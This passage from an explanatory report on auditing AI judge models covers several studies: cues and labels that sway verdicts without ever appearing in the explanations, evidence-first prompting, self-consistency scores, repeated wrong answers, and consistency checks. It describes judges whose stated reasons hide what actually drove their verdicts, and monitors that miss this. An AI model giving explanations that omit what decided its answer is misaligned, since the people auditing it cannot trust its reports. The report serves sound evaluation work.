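Their other experiment is less convincing. They sampled many explanations for each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the cue. With the professor cue, that chance reached almost 90% for Google's Gemma 3 model after 16 samples. But if each explanation had a one-in-eight chance of mentioning the professor, 16 independent samples would include at least one mention 88% of the time. An auditor who read one explanation per verdict would still miss the cue in seven out of eight cases. Two other cues, an answer key in the metadata and black squares marking an answer, hardly appeared in the small models' explanations however many samples the researchers took.

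The language model used to detect mentions of the cue was also unreliable. It found only 31% of the explanations that mentioned the cue, and only 36% of the explanations it flagged actually mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the editing tests on explanations that contained none of the cue's words, and reached the same conclusions.

According to Young's summary, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in August 2025 that a model's reasoning can be informative even when its visible explanation is unfaithful. For example, a monitor that looks for signs of cheating can benefit from reasoning that mentions it only some of the time. But an explanation that leaves out a label, whether it is unfaithful or merely incomplete, does not help an auditor determine if the label changed a particular verdict.

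### Labels attached to the answers under review

Answering multiple-choice questions is quite different from judging texts. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They gave each text an invented label for who wrote it or when, then swapped the labels.

GPT-4o chose the first of two answers to a factual question 72% of the time when labels dated the first to 2025 and the second to 1950. When the dates were swapped, it chose the first answer 42% of the time. The answers' wording was the same in both cases, so the labels moved its choices by 30 percentage points. Neither model's explanations ever mentioned the labels.

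Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and more kinds of label. When the judges compared stories, the dates moved their choices by anywhere from 9 points (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 71 points (Claude 3 Haiku). When comparing factual answers, Gemma 3 mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%. On stories, they mentioned the dates in only 0% and 5%, although the dates still moved both judges' choices by about 30 points.

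A judge could sometimes reasonably take the date into account, since an explanation of a scientific topic from 1950 may well be out of date. This applies less to fiction, and it would not explain why the judges left the date out of their reasons.

The prompt printed in *The Silent Judge* requires the model to give its choice first and then a brief reason. The results therefore show only that reasons written after a verdict can hide the effect of a label, not how often reasoning written before the verdict would do so.

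### Writing the evidence before the verdict

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether a different prompt makes judges less sensitive to labels. Their five judges were Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each judge compared 1,000 pairs of summaries and could declare a tie.

In most of the experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so neither should have been clearly better. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. Any strong preference that appeared after the researchers added labels would therefore be hard to attribute to quality.

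The judges saw the pairs under several conditions, including a blind one with no labels. The "true" labels attributed the first summary to a language model and the second to an older summarising program, although a language model had written both summaries in the paraphrased pairs. The flipped labels swapped these attributions. Placebo labels were credible-looking badges that carried no information. In a final condition, the judge gave a verdict under flipped labels, then saw the "true" ones and could revise it.

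Tapwal and colleagues compared three prompts. The direct prompt asked which summary was better and why. The criteria-based prompt named accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The evidence-first prompt, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, split the work into stages:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion and supports each note with a quotation. It gives no scores and no verdict.
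2. The software locks the notes, so the judge cannot change them later.
3. The judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only the locked notes.
4. The scores are combined into a verdict, with a one-sentence justification that refers to the notes.

They also tried two changes of style, padding a summary with redundant text and giving it a more confident tone without changing the facts. The table shows the range across the five judges.

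| | Direct | Criteria-based | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties in the blind condition | 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts changed after the true labels appeared | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift towards the confident summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |

With the direct prompt and no labels, Gemma 2 preferred the first summary in 540 pairs and the second in 460. With placebo badges, the split became 960 to 40. With the evidence-first prompt, Gemma 2 declared a tie on more than 92% of pairs, both with and without the badges.

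The criteria-based prompt was the most vulnerable to padding and confident wording. Naming a criterion such as fluency may give the judge a way to justify rewarding smoother or more assertive text. Tapwal and colleagues describe this prompt as making the judge reason through the criteria first, but the printed version has the judge give its verdict before its explanation. The result may therefore be weak evidence about a judge that does work through each criterion before deciding.

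Ties explain part of the evidence-first prompt's stability. A judge that called every pair a tie would never change its verdict but would be useless for choosing between summaries. A tie was usually the right verdict on these pairs, so the high rate of ties is not a fault here. The reported results don't show how often the evidence-first judges would pick the better summary when one was clearly better. Tapwal and colleagues tested pairs with a real difference in quality, but did not report the results separately for each prompt.

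Some of the label results are also hard to explain. With the direct prompt, Mistral chose the first summary in all 1,000 pairs, under both the true and the flipped labels. A judge that favoured one label would have switched to the other summary when the labels were flipped. Yet when Mistral gave its verdicts under flipped labels and then saw the true ones, it changed 76% of them. If all these figures come from the same pairs, most of its revised verdicts differed from those it gave when it saw the true labels from the start. Being told that the labels had been wrong may have prompted Mistral to change its verdict, whatever the new labels were.

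The experiment covered only small models and pairs of summaries. Tapwal and colleagues gave no confidence intervals, did not repeat the runs with different random seeds and did not measure how much extra computation the staged prompt needs. The large difference between the prompts makes evidence-first prompting worth trying on other judges, but the exact percentages will probably not carry over.

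The printed evidence-first prompt still shows the labels while the judge writes its notes, so a label could affect which quotations the judge selects. Removing the labels from the prompt is simpler and safer. Evidence-first prompting is more useful against bias from length and tone, which an auditor cannot easily remove from an answer.

### Whether the verdict follows from the judge's own scores

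When a judge model scores several criteria and then gives an overall verdict, auditors can also check its explanation by testing whether the scores predict the verdict. They should if the criteria decided it.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tried this with four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. Each judge compared two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers fitted an equation of the form

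overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + error

and calculated how much of the variation in the verdicts it left unexplained. They also tried a more flexible version, in which the effect of one criterion could depend on another.

The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was 52% for QwQ-32B with reasoning and about 60% without. It was 71% for the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with reasoning and 87% to 90% without. An auditor who saw only DeepSeek-R1's five scores would have had little idea which answer it preferred overall.

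Some of this variation may be legitimate. The prompt told the judge to consider how much each criterion mattered for the request, so correctness might matter more in a mathematics problem than in a poem. An equation with the same weights for every request cannot account for such differences. Random variation and replies the software failed to read would also add to the unexplained share.

A good fit would not prove that the scores produced the verdict either. A judge might choose the winner first and then give it high marks on every criterion. Scores on most criteria were strongly correlated, often above 0.93, which could reflect this habit or could mean that good answers tend to be good in several ways at once.

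### Whether another model can find the faulty step

An auditor with too many explanations to read may ask another model to look for faulty reasoning. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) measured how well this works on 450 mathematics solutions in which human reviewers had approved every step. In each solution, a language model rewrote one step so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the steps before it.

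Mittal and Arike first had three judge models from 2025 assess the altered step, given only the steps before it. They then gave the models the whole solution and asked them to locate the error, if there was one. They also gave the models the original solutions to count false alarms.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step: faulty step detected | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
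| Single step: sound step flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution: faulty solution flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: exact step found | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution: sound solution flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions contain a faulty step. At these rates, o4-mini would flag about 94 of those 100 and about 364 of the 900 sound solutions, so only about one flag in five would be right. Showing the judge one step at a time reduces false alarms per step, but a long solution has many steps at which the judge could raise one.

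The judges were also poor at noticing missing steps. After Mittal and Arike removed 70% of the steps from the middle part of each solution, the judges still gave average completeness scores of 2.9 to 3.3 out of 4, compared with an average reference score of 2.2. GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores with access to the original solution and the deleted steps, so they are not a fully independent standard.

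These tests check whether the steps follow from one another, not whether they determined the answer. A model could reach its answer through a cue and then write a flawless derivation, and a judge that checks the derivation would find nothing wrong.

### What an auditor can infer from an explanation

Some reasoning can establish that a verdict is right, whatever caused the judge to give it. If a judge rejects the answer 10,800 and writes that a week has 7 × 24 × 60 = 10,080 minutes, an auditor who checks the multiplication can confirm that the answer is wrong, even if a label also influenced the judge.

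An explanation that praises an answer's depth or clarity doesn't prove that those qualities decided the verdict. It may describe the answer accurately but omit the label or padding that changed the verdict. The auditor can test for this by removing or swapping the suspected cue and counting how many verdicts change.

Searching the explanations for mentions of a cue, such as the words "expert" or "recent", takes very little effort. A match is worth following up because it can reveal information in the prompt that the judge should not have seen. The judge may have used the cue even if the search finds no matches.

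A clear mistake in the reasoning gives the auditor less reason to trust the verdict but does not show that the verdict is wrong. The judge may not have relied on the faulty step, or a second mistake may have cancelled the first. The auditor should check the verdict against a trusted solution or source before reversing it. If another model reported the mistake, the auditor should first confirm that it is real.

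## Asking the same question many times

A single explanation comes from one run of the judge model, and another run might produce the opposite verdict with an equally fluent explanation. Auditors can estimate how often this happens by running the same prompt many times.

### From repeated samples to a vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed the standard procedure:

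1. Write a prompt that makes the model reason before it answers.
2. Run the prompt K times at a temperature above 0, starting afresh each time.
3. Extract the final answer from each reply and ignore the reasoning.
4. Take the answer that occurs most often.

The same samples give the self-consistency score, with n_majority as the number of runs that end in the majority answer:

C = n_majority / K

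The method assumes that many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong ones. In one of the paper's examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. At temperature 0, Google's PaLM model did not subtract the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

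Wang and colleagues designed the vote to raise accuracy. They also noticed that answers with a higher C were more often correct, and suggested that a low C could signal uncertainty. Developers have since used C as a confidence score to decide whether to accept an answer, pass the question to a stronger model or decline to answer.

The assumption that mistakes scatter holds less well for judges. An arithmetic problem has many possible wrong answers, but a judge that can only write "correct" or "incorrect" has just one wrong verdict available for each item, so its mistakes on that item all agree.

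C is also only an estimate. If a judge would reach one of two verdicts 70% of the time in the long run, ten samples give a C between 0.6 and 0.8 in about seven trials out of ten, and fifty samples narrow that range to roughly 0.64 to 0.76. Three samples give very little information, because a judge that is evenly split between two verdicts will still return the same verdict all three times in a quarter of trials.

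### Grouping free-text answers by meaning

Software can count identical labels or numbers, but two sentences can make the same claim in different words. In 2023, Potsawee Manakul and colleagues proposed SelfCheckGPT. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) describes it as using disagreement between samples to detect made-up claims without a reference text. If a model writes several biographies of the same person and only one mentions a Nobel Prize, that claim is suspect.

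Semantic entropy, a measure that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues used to detect such claims in 2024, first sorts the samples into groups with the same meaning. A smaller language model checks each pair of answers for entailment, meaning that if one answer is true, the other must be true as well. Two answers belong together if each entails the other. The measure is then

H = −Σ p_g × ln(p_g)

where p_g is the share of samples in group g. Suppose a model explains ten times why a bridge closed. Six answers blame corrosion in various words, three blame a flood and one blames a lorry crash. H is about 0.90. It would be 2.30 if all ten explanations differed, and 0 if all ten agreed.

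Grouping answers by a strict two-way entailment test can separate answers that most readers would count as the same. For example, "rust in the main cables" entails "corrosion", but not the reverse, because the corrosion could be elsewhere.

### Repetition removes noise and leaves bias

Suppose a judge choosing between two verdicts on an item picks the wrong one 70% of the time. The table shows how likely the majority verdict is to be wrong as the number of samples grows.

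| Samples | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 11 | 92% |
| 50 | 99.8% |

Majority voting filters out random variation between samples, leaving the verdict the judge is most likely to give. If the judge has a 70% chance of judging a particular question correctly each time, the majority verdict from fifty samples will almost certainly be correct.

A set of 100 items might contain 60 on which the judge is right 70% of the time and 40 on which it is wrong 70% of the time. A single sample per item gives an average accuracy of 54%, and a majority vote over fifty samples gives about 60%. Overall accuracy improves, but the judge now gets almost all of the 40 difficult items wrong. C doesn't help identify these items because it averages about 0.7 in both groups.

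*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found this pattern in two small models answering GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Going from one sample to 64 raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B. Yet voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the majority answer was correct 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

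### Fifty samples per question from GPT-4.1

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well C works as a confidence score. The analysis covers 265,000 samples that 53 people, whom Ding calls runners, collected for a graduate computer science assignment. They used three OpenAI models from 2025, listed here from largest to smallest: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano.

The questions came from GPQA Diamond and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Each runner compared two conditions on the same questions, with 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1. Some compared nano with mini, others compared mini with GPT-4.1, and the rest compared mini with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. On average, 2.5 runners tested each question under each condition, so Ding could see whether an error recurred when someone else wrote the prompt.

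Spearman's correlation between C and whether the majority answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across the twelve combinations of condition and benchmark. All twelve correlations were clearly above zero, so C carries some information about correctness. It was more informative on AIME (0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38), as one would expect if wrong answers scatter more widely among AIME's thousand possible answers.

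The GPQA results show the effect of trusting every answer with a C of at least 0.8. GPT-4.1-mini without chain of thought appears twice because different runners compared it with different alternatives.

| Condition | Average C | Majority correct | C at least 0.8 | Wrong among those | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, compared with GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.30 |
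| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, compared with chain of thought | 0.80 | 52% | 59% | 39% | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with chain of thought | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.22 |

GPT-4.1's repeated answers were more consistent than those of any other model in the table, but no more accurate than mini's. Its correlation between C and correctness was the lowest of the twelve.

Calibration error measures how far a confidence score is from the actual success rate. The analyst sorts the answers into groups b with similar values of C, finds the gap between average C and the share correct in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

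calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share correct in b − average C in b|

If a group of answers has an average C of 0.9 and 60% of them are correct, the gap is 0.3. For GPT-4.1, the overall difference between average C and the share correct is also 0.41 (0.89 − 0.48), so C overstated accuracy at nearly every level of agreement. Part of the error comes from the four-option format, because C can't fall below 0.25 even when a model guesses.

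A score can be badly calibrated and still rank the answers usefully. A risk-coverage curve tests the ranking. The analyst ranks the answers from highest to lowest C, keeps the top part, and plots the share of answers kept (coverage) against the share of those that are wrong (risk). A good score gives low risk at low coverage.

The table contains two points on each curve. Keeping every GPT-4.1 answer gives 100% coverage and a risk of 52%. Keeping only those with a C of at least 0.8 cuts coverage to 77% but lowers the risk only to 48%. For mini with chain of thought, the same cut-off reduces the risk from 42% to 28% but discards 41% of the answers. The chain-of-thought prompt made the majority answer correct more often, but there was only weak evidence that it made C a better guide.

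### Confident errors that recur

Ding counts a model as confidently wrong on a question when C is at least 0.8 and no more than 30% of the samples are correct. GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every runner who asked on 28% of the GPQA questions, and for at least one runner on half of them. Some of these cases may be faults in the benchmark, because a few questions appeared to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct.

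Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to test how much of this agreement a fixed preference could explain. For each question, they used the other runners' samples to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated independent draws at those rates and measured the agreement when the majority was wrong. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The rest could come from the runners' different prompts, which may have shifted the model's preference between runs. A fixed preference explained nearly all of the agreement in five open-weight models tested with a fixed procedure.

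The preference can come from the order of the options instead of their content. Ding ran a control on 48 GPQA questions, with 50 samples in the original order and 50 in each of two shuffled orders. The content of GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer stayed the same across all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's on 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, although random choice would give 25%.

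After shuffling, accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1. A bias against option D doesn't fully explain the drop, because the correct answers were also spread evenly over the four letters in the original order. The models may have partly memorised the published questions, or the drop might be smaller in a bigger sample.

### Asking the model how confident it is

Asking a model to state its confidence takes less computation than asking it the same question many times. Ding compared three scores on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1-mini. C had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence (from 0 to 100) and 0.19 for the probability it gave to the word "True" when asked about its own answer. With so few questions, the differences could be due to chance, and the software could read a stated confidence for only 39 of the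 50.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison on a larger scale, with three open-weight reasoning models and 17 sets of questions. It rated each score by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for guessing.

| Subject | Stated confidence, 8 samples | C, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
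|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 81.4% | 79.4% | 84.2% | 88.4% |
| Science and engineering | 78.3% | 75.5% | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| Humanities and other subjects | 72.6% | 71.3% | 74.9% | 77.0% |

The combined score averages C and the mean confidence that the model stated in the samples supporting the majority answer. With two samples, it beat either score alone with eight, so an auditor already repeating a question should ask for a confidence figure in each reply. The combined score was weakest on law, at 68.1% with eight samples.

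### Saving samples and acting on the score

Taking fifty samples is unnecessary when the first few all agree. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus has formed. The rule needed an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, and the share of wrong majorities stayed the same. For mini with chain of thought, it reduced the number of samples by 82%. Early agreement is a good sign that more samples will not change the majority, whether or not the majority is right.

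Using C to choose between models was less successful. When Ding simulated sending low-agreement questions from a cheaper model to a more expensive one, accuracy on GPQA peaked at 36%, compared with 40% when GPT-4.1-mini answered every question. Switching to GPT-4.1 didn't help because it was more expensive but no better on these questions.

Sethi separates the ability to find errors from the ability to fix them. If a system replaces answers that have low agreement,

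change in accuracy = share changed from wrong to right − share changed from right to wrong

Even if a score flagged every wrong answer, accuracy wouldn't improve if each replacement was also wrong. In practice, an auditor can use a low C as a reason to send the item to a person or check it against a trusted source. Discarding the item instead lowers the error rate among the remaining verdicts but doesn't correct any of them.

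### Wrong answers shared between providers

Ding also ran a smaller, exploratory check on three Claude models from Anthropic, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average C, 0.94, and reached at least 0.8 on 88% of the questions, but 36% of those confident answers were wrong. The error rate on confident answers was 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus was right on 58% of all the questions and Sonnet on 63%, a difference of only two or three questions.

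Haiku, Sonnet and Opus often gave the same wrong answers as GPT-4.1. Haiku and GPT-4.1 missed 15 of the same questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67%). To allow for each model's preference for certain letters, Ding shuffled the wrong answers among the questions and recounted the matches, which gave an expected rate of 31%. The expected and observed rates were 38% and 71% for Sonnet, and 27% and 50% for Opus, although the Opus result could be chance because Opus and GPT-4.1 had only 12 missed questions in common. All four models missed six of the 46 questions they had in common.

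Shared training data or faulty questions could produce these matches. In either case, a model from another company may confirm a wrong answer, which limits how much evidence a panel of models can add.

### Reasoning models and newer models

Ding's main data lack a record of the exact model versions and the dates of the runs. Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with known versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini and again found higher agreement for GPT-4.1 at the same accuracy. Both models are well behind those now in use, and neither reasons unless the prompt asks it to. The models were also answering exam questions, so the results are only indirect evidence about verdicts on other models' answers.

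Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the effect of trained reasoning by switching it on and off in two Qwen3 models, with eight samples per question on five benchmarks. The main measure was the chance that two wrong samples for the same question give the same wrong answer. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. On GPQA Diamond, it rose from 65% to 77% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 61% to 74% in the 32-billion-parameter model. The effect remained among questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so it wasn't simply a result of reasoning leaving harder questions unsolved.

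Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors on mathematics with or without reasoning. C still ranked answers well, though slightly less well with reasoning. On a mathematics benchmark, a correct answer from the smaller model had a higher C than a wrong one 92% of the time with reasoning and 95% without.

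*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports that C tracks correctness in reasoning models, across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but warns that C is not itself the probability of a correct answer. The problem lies mainly in errors that every sample repeats. Tan, Sun and colleagues found in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) that these errors did not become rarer as models grew, whereas inconsistent errors did. According to Althoubi's summary of their results, semantic entropy gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty than a correct one 88% of the time when the errors were inconsistent, but only 46% when every sample made the same error.

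Current models still make such errors. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng et al., 2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and other models 1,700 difficult questions, mostly at graduate level or from law exams. Each question appeared eight times with the options in different orders, and the models reasoned at low effort. Even when a model chose the same option all eight times, the answer was often wrong. Agreement across different orders is harder to reach than agreement across exact repeats, so repeating the questions unchanged would probably not have given a lower error rate.

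*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) sampled eight answers to each medical question with Qwen3-8B. All eight agreed on 746 questions from the MedQA benchmark, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Semantic entropy is zero when all the answers agree, so it cannot flag these errors. The researchers instead searched for documents that contradicted the agreed answer and asked the model again. It changed its answer more often when the original was wrong (14.0% to 26.5% of the time, depending on the dataset) than when it was right (3.3% to 5.5%), but it still kept most of the wrong answers.

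### How often judges repeat their own scores

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran each of three open-weight judges three times on the same items with the same settings. On SummaC, the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article. On MT-Bench, they picked the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie.

The figures below for agreement between runs are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as Cohen's kappa does, but can handle more than two sets of ratings. A common threshold for good agreement is 0.8. Accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates on SummaC, measured against human labels.

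| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 (32 billion parameters) | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the items. Part of the variation may come from the task, since human judges of those conversations agreed at an alpha of 0.48. Taking the majority verdict of three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching sampling off harms accuracy, but the loss compared with a single sampled run is less than one point for each judge.

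Newer judge models tend to answer more consistently when asked the same question again. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports a test in which judges had to find the step where an AI agent went wrong. GPT-6 models gave the same answer in all three passes on most of the agents' records, whereas GPT-5.5 and o3 did so on a minority.

A judge can also be highly repeatable because it uses only a small part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges' ratings varied between samples but clustered near the top of the scale. Two runs of such a judge will often match by chance. Alpha corrects for this, but the share of identical scores does not. Neither measure detects position bias.

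### Why temperature 0 hides uncertainty

An auditor can make most judges look reliable by setting the temperature to 0. Earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues found that judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 94% of the items identical scores across three runs at temperature 0.

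Suppose one judge would write "correct" with a probability of 51% and another with a probability of 99%. At temperature 0, both write "correct" every time and C is 1, so the auditor can't tell that the first judge was almost undecided. A judge that reasons repeats a single line of reasoning at temperature 0, so the auditor doesn't see any others that would have led to a different verdict. The few remaining differences come from the computing service. In Sethi's test of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, repeats at temperature 0 differed on one of 60 mathematics problems.

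*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how temperature affects essay scores. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated scores, depending on the judge. Each judge was about equally harsh at both temperatures, with average scores differing by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. Lowering the temperature made the scores more repeatable but didn't make harsh judges fairer, and averaging more runs "sharpens a biased estimate".

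When a judge answers without reasoning, the probability of its verdict token, where the provider reveals it, can show how undecided the judge is. After a chain of thought, this probability mostly shows how firmly the finished reasoning points to one verdict. Bahuguna examined samples from Qwen2.5-7B that disagreed with the majority answer. In the typical case, the model still favoured its chosen letter over the next most likely one by several hundred million to one. Only sampling again, with new reasoning each time, showed that the model often chose a different answer.

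An auditor should therefore measure C at the temperature the judge normally uses, and report the temperature and number of samples with the result. Comparing two judges' C values means little if one ran at 0.2 and the other at 1. Where the provider fixes the temperature, a difference in C may reflect that choice as much as the judge's uncertainty about the items.

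## Changing the question and checking that the verdicts fit together

Repeating a question shows how much a judge's verdict varies by chance, but it cannot reveal a consistent bias. To look for one, an auditor can ask a second question whose correct answer depends on that of the first, and check whether both verdicts can be true.

### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a model gives a football team a 50% chance of winning a tournament. Until the tournament is over, nobody can say whether that was a good forecast. But if the same model gives the team a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the two numbers is wrong, because a team cannot win without surviving the group stage.

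Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. If some questions x₁, x₂, … stand in a known relation P, then their correct answers y₁, y₂, … must stand in a relation Q:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂, …)

In the football example, P is the fact that winning requires surviving the group stage, and Q is the rule that the probability of winning cannot exceed the probability of surviving the group stage. If a model's answers break Q, the auditor knows without an answer key that at least one answer is wrong. The contradiction does not show which one, and both may be wrong.

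A judge can pass this test and still give wrong verdicts. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer never contradicts itself, because length puts answers in a consistent order, just as quality would.

Even a highly skilled program can give inconsistent judgements. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human player, on 200,000 positions without pawns or castling. Rotating or mirroring such a board leaves each side's chances unchanged, yet in 0.6% of positions the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

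### Swapping the order and rewording the question

The easiest change is to swap the order of the two answers. The judge should still pick the same answer, or still give a tie if it gave one before.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) ran this check on eight judges that compared chatbot answers containing advertisements. On average, 31.4% of their verdicts failed to reverse correctly, and the most stable judge failed on 24.4%. If every comparison has a correct verdict, at least one of the two verdicts in each pair that failed must be wrong, so the average judge was wrong at least 15.7% of the time.

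Rewording a question tests whether the verdict depends on the phrasing. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for forecasts using several versions of each question. For example, they asked whether the share of Cavendish bananas in global exports would fall below 50% by 2035, and also whether the Cavendish's contribution to worldwide banana exports would drop under 50% before 2035. The highest and lowest forecasts differed by more than 20 percentage points for 12.5% of the questions. Asking the identical question four times produced less than a fifth as many large differences, so chance explains only a small part of the result.

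The effect can depend on which part of the text changes. In the same paper, an older language model predicted whether legal cases involved a human rights violation. Its predictions rarely changed when the researchers paraphrased a randomly chosen fact, but half of its "no violation" predictions flipped when they paraphrased the fact the model gave the most weight.

A reworded question is a fair test only if its correct answer stays the same. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (2026) translated 419 judging tasks into Chinese and used software to check for missing text, large drops in length and altered numbers. The software flagged 19 tasks, although some flags could be false alarms, since correctly converting units also changes the numbers. The judges also compared good English answers with Chinese translations of the same answers. The expected verdict was a tie, so a judge that often chose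 one version was showing a language preference.

### Negation and probabilities that must add up

An auditor can also ask a judge a question and its opposite. If the judge answers "yes" when asked whether a proof is valid, it should answer "no" when asked whether the same proof contains an error that makes it invalid. If it gives probabilities instead, the probabilities it assigns to "yes" on the two questions must add up to 100%.

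In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested forecasts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 against four such rules. The last two columns give the share of cases with a large violation (more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1).

| Check | What must hold | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that women will and will not hold over half of US Senate seats in 2035 add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
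| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a question get the same forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The forecast for the men's 100-metre record does not get slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule can be written as P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A), where each side is the probability that A and B both happen. If a model puts A at 40%, B at 50% and A given B at 60%, the probability of both is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. To be consistent, the model must put B given A at 75%, because 0.75 × 0.4 is also 30%. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on the three simpler checks but only slightly better on this one.

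Some rules specify only which way a verdict may move when the facts change. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then altered their criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail at first but granted it when the suspect's record was worse. Hardly anyone would defend both decisions together, even if people disagree about who deserves bail.

### Measuring how badly probabilities conflict

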